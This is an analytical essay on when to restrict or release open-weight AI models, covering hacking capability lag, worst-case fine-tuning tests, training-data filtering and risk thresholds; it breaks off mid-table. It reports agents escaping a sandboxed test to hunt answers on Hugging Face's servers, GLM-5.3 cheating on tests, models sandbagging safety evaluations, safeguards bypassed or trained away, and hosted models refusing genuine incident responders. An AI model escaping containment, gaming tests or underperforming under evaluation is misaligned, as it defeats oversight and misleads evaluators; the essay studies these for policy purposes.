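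Finding a vulnerability protects nobody until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can help an attacker. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks that compromised six recent versions of Firefox. With about $1,000 of computing, it could produce a web page that read the files and stole the saved passwords of anyone who opened it. A count of vulnerabilities found, or even fixed, therefore overstates how much a head start has achieved.

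### How far behind open-weight models are

Nobody has measured how quickly attackers find substitutes. The closest measure is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its own unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

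AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technical person with no security training to ones suited to an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The models also had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on the network as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and had not been the best of its time.

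The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere. As Commey points out, the figures exclude the attacker's labour and the work of getting into a target's network.

The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack, and AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be a little shorter. The results also apply only to hacking, so they don't show how long an open-weight model would take to match a closed one at, say, designing a biological virus.

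AISI warned that open-weight models might not catch up as quickly with the big improvement that closed models had made in April. At first, open-weight models seemed well behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the American government's testing centre, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on the same network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which the best models achieved for about 20 of the flaws.

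In December the gap looked much the same as it had in July. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newer model with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That difference is too small to mean anything, but each success cost only about $42, which is bad news. Neither model could break into AISI's hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already beaten.

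| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | attack on a network | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | combined hacking index | between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | attacks on new networks | Mythos 5 | about 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | general ability | Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

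The figure for GLM-5.3 comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, who caution that some scores on the index rest on only a few tests. They report a longer lag than AISI because they counted back from October, when GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking, while AISI counts from one model's release to the other's. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 was only four or five months behind GPT-5.5.

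The lag grows every day until somebody publishes the weights of a better model. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out, and 93 days behind by 3 December. He also found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, both attackers and defenders would have to wait longer for substitutes.

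Even a perfect measurement of the lag would not give Commey's substitution rates, because a state agency may steal the withheld model long before anyone publishes an equivalent, and a small criminal group may be unable to run the equivalent once it is published. The lag is best read as a rough limit on how long withholding can keep a capability from people who rely on published models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

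A restriction delayed a defender during the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. They escaped through an unknown flaw in the software Artifactory and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July.

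According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines. They collected passwords and keys there and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's automated monitoring, which itself used language models, detected the intrusion. The company did not yet know whose models it was dealing with.

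The hosted models that refused to help with much of the investigation were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini. The log of the break-in was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Using GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, the staff reconstructed the attack and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. None of the stolen credentials in the log left the company.

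Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers before they need it, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Diana Kelley, the security chief of Noma Security, makes a similar point in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, blaming the lack of a way for genuine investigators to prove who they are and get past the safeguards. Commey suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode for identified responders, or that critical organisations could hold a vetted model privately without anyone publishing its weights.

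Nobody has compared how well different models would have done the same work. The incident is good evidence that defenders need at least one capable model they control. It is weaker evidence for publishing each new model as it appears, because GLM-5.2 was good enough despite being months behind the best closed models at hacking.

### When to lift a restriction

A developer or government has good reason to lift a restriction when substitutes are widely available, when defences are in place, or when the model's safeguards can survive modification. Any one of these conditions may be enough, but it is easy to conclude too early that one has been met.

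A substitute should count only if it performs the dangerous task about as well and the people the restriction was meant to stop can use it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, notes that attackers who use a hosted model leave a record of their methods and targets with the provider. They may therefore prefer a slightly weaker model that they can run privately. He estimates that eight high-end processors are enough to run GLM-5.2, and expects criminals to start selling access to such models, which would let attackers with no hardware of their own use them.

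In June 2026, when the American export order had taken Mythos 5 offline, Saxe objected that defenders had lost a closely monitored model just as attackers gained an unmonitored one. The government soon began to relent. On 26 June, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*, it let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, including defenders such as cyber defence firms and operators of critical infrastructure.

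Sometimes only capable attackers have a substitute for the model. Withholding it then does not hinder them, and is worthwhile only if it prevents enough casual misuse and lasting harm to outweigh what defenders lose. Decision-makers would need to estimate how many people could attack only with the published model. Commey lists this among the quantities that nobody has measured.

He recommends judging whether defences are in place by concrete results, such as tested fixes, protected systems and help for organisations that could not install the fixes alone. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks and prioritises AI-found vulnerabilities and passes them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures on how quickly vulnerabilities are fixed, which would help to decide when a restriction can end. Some old equipment will never receive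 a fix, so waiting until every system is safe would make the restriction permanent. A more realistic condition would cover only the most important systems. For biological weapons, the condition would require defences such as working vaccines and screening of DNA orders.

Durable safeguards are the furthest off, at least for hacking. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, without retraining the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. A developer could instead publish a version that never learned the dangerous skill and keep hosting the full one. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because hacking relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

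### What happened with encryption

The United States has lifted a similar restriction before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Mass-market programs were easy to export only if they used short keys, typically 40 bits, which a determined attacker could find by trying every possibility. Netscape therefore offered a browser with strong encryption at home and one with weak encryption abroad. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break the weak encryption in eight days.

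The government wanted American intelligence to be able to read the messages of foreign states and criminals. But the mathematics was public, so programmers in other countries could write their own encryption software. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors for no gain in security. Online shopping also needed strong encryption everywhere.

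The government relaxed its encryption export controls in steps. In 1996 it offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for up to two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. It dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it began allowing exports of retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Lawsuits added to the pressure. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls on encryption source code violated free speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

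The restriction caused security problems long after it ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which some software still supported.

The clearest lesson from restrictions on encryption is that a restriction loses its purpose when foreign substitutes are common, and that the rules can take years to change in response. But model weights differ from encryption. Encryption mainly protects whoever uses it, so spreading it made most people safer, though it made the work of police and intelligence agencies somewhat harder. A model that can find security flaws is as useful for breaking into a computer as for defending one.

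Substitutes for encryption were also much easier to produce. A competent programmer can write a cipher from a textbook description and run it on any computer, but only a few developers can train a leading AI model. If they all withheld their weights, the restriction could last longer than the one on encryption did. The decision of 2000 settled most of the encryption question because the strong ciphers of that time are still strong, but lifting a restriction on one AI model settles little about the next, which may have abilities the first lacked.

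### Expiry dates

An open-ended restriction lasts until somebody ends it, and the people best placed to end it may not want to. Commey notes that hosted access brings a developer subscriptions and data about its users whether or not the delay protects anyone. Officials also have a reason to be cautious, because the public will blame them for a disaster that follows a release but will rarely notice benefits it never received. With an expiry date, the restriction ends unless somebody makes a case for extending it.

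Computer security already has deadlines of this kind. When Google's Project Zero team finds a flaw in another company's software, it normally gives the company 90 days to fix it and then publishes the details, fixed or not. If the company meets the deadline, the team usually waits until 30 days after the fix comes out to publish, so users have time to install it. The company cannot gain by stalling, because the team will publish the details anyway.

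Putting an expiry date on the decision to withhold a model's weights would be safer than publishing them automatically on a fixed date. When the decision expired, the developer would have to publish the weights or justify another fixed term, with evidence about substitutes and about the defences people had installed since the last decision. Under automatic publication, the danger might be greater than anyone expected, or defenders might not be ready, and nobody could take the weights back. Extending a restriction by mistake loses some months of benefits, which is usually the smaller error while useful evidence is still arriving.

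The capability lag gives some idea of how long a term should be. If open-weight models catch up in hacking after four to seven months, a two-year restriction would, for well over a year, delay only people who cannot run the substitutes or are not allowed to. A first review after about four months would come before most substitutes appear. Nobody has a comparable measurement for models that might help somebody make a biological weapon, and the defences take much longer to build. Terms for those models could reasonably be longer, and when a term ended, the weights could stay private until outside reviewers agreed to their release.

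Setting an end date for a restriction should not prevent an earlier review. Commey would reopen a decision whenever somebody publishes comparable weights abroad, the price of running models falls sharply, users turn out to have removed the safeguards, or defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised. For example, if Anthropic had put a one-year restriction on Mythos 5 in June 2026, it would have had to reconsider it in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, seven months before the restriction was due to end.

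## How can anyone tell that a model has crossed the line?

Nobody can sensibly impose or lift a restriction without measuring what the model can do. An open-weight model is harder to measure than a hosted one because the model criminals use may not be the one the developer tested. People who download the weights can train away the refusals, teach the model more about a dangerous subject, or connect it to better tools. A developer therefore learns little about the danger by counting how often its finished model refuses to help with a weapon.

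### The released model and what others can make of it

Yet developers of open-weight models had mostly reported refusal counts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain why this wasn't good enough for gpt-oss, the pair of models OpenAI was about to release. With some extra training, they produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and answered general science questions as well as before.

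Removing a model's refusals exposes more dangerous ability when the model is large. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compares models with their safeguards intact to the same models without them, and calls the difference in dangerous ability the "safety gap". In tests of biochemistry and hacking on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, the gap widened with size. Small models have little dangerous knowledge, so removing their refusals makes little difference. As models improve, a low score from a model that is refusing becomes more misleading.

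For this reason, Tse and colleagues would let a developer publish weights freely only if the remaining risk is acceptable for likely modified versions as well as the original. The developer must then decide how much modification to expect. Assuming an attacker with unlimited money makes the test pointless, because such an attacker could build its own model without the release. But a developer that considers only unskilled amateurs will miss modifications that a skilled team could make and then share with them.

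### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues chose to model an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own methods on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. This is a worst-case test, which evaluates a model after its safeguards are gone and further training has pushed it towards misuse.

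For biology, they trained the model to search the web and to answer questions from specialist collections, some public and some OpenAI's own. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse. The team used four tests of its own:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
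|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | 54% | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Tacit Knowledge | answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 80% | one point better | about equal to Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | about 20% | worse | no clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | explain what went wrong in 52 unpublished procedures | from 12 specialists with doctorates | worse | clearly better |

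The Gryphon test shows how much of a model's ability refusals can hide. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer, while the retrained version beat the experts. On ProtocolQA, the retrained model still scored below the experts, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

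Training for hacking achieved much less. The team used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The retrained model did slightly better on those than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Several other methods of drawing out more ability added at most four percentage points. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. An attacker could make that many attempts in private when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

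OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed these results before the release and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached the level OpenAI calls "High" in biology, chemistry or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

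The study improves on counting refusals, but its weaknesses bias the results in both directions. It did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so it probably overstated how much capability gpt-oss added beyond theirs. A patient attacker might also have got further than the study did, because its training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, its tools were simple, and it never tried adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

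The margin of safety in biology may also have been small. The retrained model performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had placed below "High". But in July 2025, a month before the release, OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat its newer ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology. OpenAI was also judging its own product. SecureBio's separate tests make that less of a worry, though they covered only biology. Wallace and colleagues caution that the results are noisy.

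### Removing knowledge before release

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer might do better to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch that differed only in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

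The filter worked in two stages. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from hazardous biology papers. More than 90% of documents were not flagged and passed without further checks. A small language model then classified each flagged document as either about the dangerous subject or only mentioning a pathogen in passing. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents.

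O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The filtered models scored badly on it but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best protections added after training could withstand. Such protections usually fail within a few hundred steps.

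This is the best evidence so far for a durable safeguard, but a filtered model could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of harmful text helped against this, but no combination they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Also, 300 million tokens is about 0.05% of the models' original training data, so an attacker with the budget OpenAI assumed and a good enough collection of texts could retrain a model on much more.

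Size is another reason for caution. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as these models, and a model that large might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

Removing only some of the biology text from a model's training data seems to do little to reduce its ability in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology collections in gpt-oss's training data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way, and the two did about equally well on biology.

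Moonshot tried removing material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. The published model was still roughly as good as Anthropic's Mythos 5 at attacking AISI's simulated networks. The 81% score is for the model as released. A worst-case test would show how much of the lost ability someone could restore by training it on the kind of material Moonshot left out.

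Filtering also requires developers to decide before training what to leave out, and they cannot easily sell the missing ability to vetted customers. A method from the research by Anthropic and AE Studio that Amodei mentioned in July might avoid this problem. If training can confine what a model learns about a dangerous subject to one part of its weights, the developer could delete that part from the published copy and keep it in the hosted one. To rely on this, a developer would have to show that the rest of the model had not picked up the same ability and that a little retraining could not restore it.

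### Three judgements of Z.ai's models

Z.ai's recent models are a useful case because the developer, a government and a rival have all assessed them. In August 2026 Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known security flaws. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives Mythos 5's score as 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's result. Axios reported that GLM-5.3 scored below Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, and that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on hacking tasks.

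CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had tested that predecessor a month earlier by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, and about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which matches AISI's result on short tasks. On ExploitBench, which gives points for each stage of an attack on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

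CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused to build an attack during ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not state a criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two groups' results probably differ because they worded their requests differently.

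On 29 September Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic likened GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3*, an article by the web host Donweb, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance. The simple techniques that usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with their safeguards switched on.

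| Assessor | Model | Hacking ability | Safeguards | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | close to the best American models | several layers added | wants customers and a name for responsibility |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | close to Opus 4.6, well behind the best | refuses open malice, helps with attacks otherwise | belongs to a government that wants American models to win |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | close to Mythos Preview | easy to get past | competes with Z.ai and favours mandatory testing |

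The three agree fairly well on ability, and others without the same interests support them. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's skill at developing attack code at more than twice GLM-5.2's, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported. That matches the improvement Z.ai had announced. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Some of the findings went against the assessor's own interest. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models. Anthropic conceded that GLM-5.3 could help defenders, and that a free model now resembled one that in April it had considered too dangerous for general release.

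Z.ai and Anthropic disagree about safeguards, partly because they mean different products. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, wrote that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained it to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, which others can undo. Z.ai may therefore be describing its hosted service accurately while Anthropic is right about the weights. Anthropic's comparison with Claude is also less fair than it looks, because Claude is a hosted model and its provider can add filters that a downloaded model lacks.

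### How tests mislead

CAISI left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place and calls its results on safeguards a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. When it measured ability, it switched off the extra filters around the American models, which makes the comparison of ability fairer. If such filters stay on, testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. SaferAI could not finish its hacking test on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing.

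Too few attempts can also hide an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time. A tester who tries ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success (0.95 to the power of ten). An attacker who tries a hundred times has a better than 99% chance of at least one. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the most the firm had recorded for any openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The figure might have been higher with more attempts.

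Other errors make a model look better than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that in separate tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions and reached some correct answers by cheating. OpenAI had guarded against this with gpt-oss by blocking every website it could find that gave away the solutions. A public test's questions may also have been in a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but on a programming test that CAISI wrote itself, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

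A model's score also depends on how its results are combined. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes two ways of combining ExploitBench results from three revisions. One credits the model with everything it achieved in any revision, and the other takes the average. The first score is always at least as high as the second, so we can't conclude from Z.ai's 54.4% and CAISI's 57.2% for Mythos Preview that the models are three points apart.

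More troublingly, a model may recognise the test and behave differently. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report cites evidence that some models have begun to underperform during safety testing. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes comparing a model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in conditions that closely match real use, and limiting safety claims to what that comparison supports. This requires deciding what counts as real use, which is especially difficult for an open-weight model because its developer never sees most of that use.

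Worst-case tests have an advantage over tests that only ask questions when a model may be holding back. They retrain the model and reward it for succeeding at the dangerous task, which should push it to stop holding back, though this is not certain to work.

### From a score to actual harm

A high score does not mean that anyone will come to harm. CyberGym mainly asks models to reproduce known flaws, which is easier than finding new ones. The Italian technology company Noze points out in *GLM-5.3* that when CyberGym's creators used models to look for new flaws, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed flaws. An attacker who has found a flaw still has to turn it into a working attack, find a victim who has not fixed the flaw and get away with the results.

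Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, observed on 6 October that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Donweb reports that he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The absence of known attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about the longer term. Victims also rarely know which model an attacker used, particularly when it ran on the attacker's own computers and left no record with a provider.

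Tests in biology measure the potential harm even less directly. Most of OpenAI's tests used harmless questions about the steps that someone making a biological weapon would find difficult. A model that answers them well may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience, and testers can't responsibly check this by letting someone try to make the weapon.

### Old models with new abilities

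A test result that was accurate at first can also be wrong six months later, because people keep improving a model after its release. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 differ only in their later training, which more than doubled the ExploitBench score in two months.

Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 could in principle have tried the same thing. Few had Z.ai's skill or computers, but the attacker that Wallace and colleagues imagined might have achieved some of what Z.ai did. CAISI's July assessment measured the downloadable model soundly but was a poor guide to what people might be able to make from it.

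Extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, which Wallace and colleagues thought unsurprising because OpenAI had already trained it thoroughly in general skills. Z.ai's experience suggests that the same result won't hold for every model. Better search tools could also supply facts that a filtered model never learned.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so it should leave a margin between the worst result it can get from the model in testing and the level at which it would refuse to publish. The size of that margin is a matter of judgement, but the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 suggests that a few percentage points would be too little.

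### How much testing is enough

Worst-case tests can cost millions of dollars, so it would be unreasonable to require them for every model that helps people write emails. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, published by the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) propose matching evaluation to the risks that downloadable weights create. They argue that existing methods, mostly designed for hosted models, miss these risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria they checked, and most met none.

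Two members of that team also worked on a more general account of proportionality, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. It grew out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, which since August 2025 has had to decide what testing European law may require of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under that law, a required test must satisfy three conditions:

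- it is suitable, meaning that it tells the regulator enough about a specific risk
- it is necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would tell the regulator as much
- it is balanced, meaning that the burden does not clearly outweigh the value of the information

Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests and moving to harder ones when the results call for it. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The first, HonestCyberEval, is inexpensive and shows the model the code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. A model that succeeds would go on to BountyBench, which resembles the work of a security professional, and then perhaps to CyberGym, which covers far more flaws and appears to cost the most.

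This is a sensible way to spare harmless models, as long as somebody keeps the tests up to date. Mougan and colleagues want a test to be sensitive, meaning that it can still register changes in ability. CyberGym was their most demanding example in February 2026, but by August GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 both scored about 84% on it. Once the best models all score near the top, a regulator needs a harder test.

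A model intended for open release should also face a worst-case test before anyone publishes its weights if it does well on the harder tests or comes close. Failing a quick test can excuse a model from this only if it fails by a wide margin, since users may later train it to do better. Mougan and colleagues treat open availability as an early sign of higher risk, which supports testing these models more strictly than hosted ones of the same ability.

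They would also weigh the burden against the provider's size. This is fair to small companies, but a pathogen designed with a small company's model would be just as dangerous. It would be better if a developer's size affected who pays for the test but not whether it happens. A government centre such as CAISI, which already downloads and tests models at public expense, could run the test.

Modified versions are the hardest to deal with because there are so many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that platforms such as Hugging Face struggle even to identify models that break their rules, and that retraining thousands of models to see what they could be made to do would take enormous computing power. A good worst-case test of the original should cover most modified versions, because the tester has already tried the kinds of changes their makers might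 make. A platform could then examine more closely only those versions whose makers had added a great deal of new training, as Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

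## How can a threshold be written down in advance?

Once testers have measured a model, somebody has to decide which results are too dangerous. A developer that decides after seeing the results can set the limit wherever suits the company. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds, or values at which a stated response is due, in advance. The evaluation group METR later compared 12 companies' safety policies and found that nine contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities. But the thresholds vary widely, and many rest on tests that only the company can run. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders therefore struggle to compare thresholds or to tell whether a model has crossed one.

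### Compute, capability, risk and harm

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to set a threshold for, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and nobody has to test the model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for reasons such as the number of businesses that use them.

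The Act partly exempts open models. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to write some of the technical documentation required of other developers. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A licence that requires large companies to negotiate separate terms, like Moonshot's for Kimi K3, probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

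An open model loses this exemption if it poses systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft or tampering. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers was scheduled to follow a year later. The compute threshold determines which models get closer scrutiny, but crossing it does not by itself prevent a developer from publishing the weights. Someone still has to decide what to do about the results of that scrutiny.

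The main problem with a compute threshold is that developers keep learning to get more ability from less compute. NTIA's *Recommendations* illustrate this with a similar measure, the number of weights. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a class of powerful models partly as those with tens of billions of weights. By the following spring, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests, although only the older model was big enough to meet the definition. NTIA also quotes a rule of thumb that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. If that saving came entirely from using fewer operations, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10²³ in 2027, far below the European threshold.

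A capability threshold is closer to what people fear, because it describes something the model can do. OpenAI's "High" level for hacking, for example, includes models that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. But how much harm an ability causes depends on who uses it and how well others are protected. Google DeepMind's hacking threshold is based instead on how much extra harm a model would cause. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no hacking threshold, although the company continued to test for hacking ability.

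A risk threshold limits the expected harm itself. For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They then multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public hosted service and less for vetted access. It can be more than 1 for open weights.

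Suppose criminals attempt a certain type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. With help from a hosted model, the criminals make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed, which raises the expected harm to $60 million, an increase of $40 million. If publishing the weights would double that increase to $80 million, a limit of $60 million on added harm would allow hosted access but not open release.

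If the model raised the success rate only to 3%, however, open release would add $50 million and the developer could publish. Nobody can estimate criminals' success rates that precisely. Small errors also compound when an attack has several stages. If each of five stages succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time, but if each succeeds 90% of the time, the figure is 59%.

Even the present level of harm is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. The team found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons.

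A threshold can also be based on observed harm. Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. A government could promise to restrict similar models after an attack on that scale. Few people would dispute such a trigger, but attackers would already have the weights. Observed harm is more useful as a reason to tighten the rules for later models, or as a threshold for repairable harms.

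| Threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
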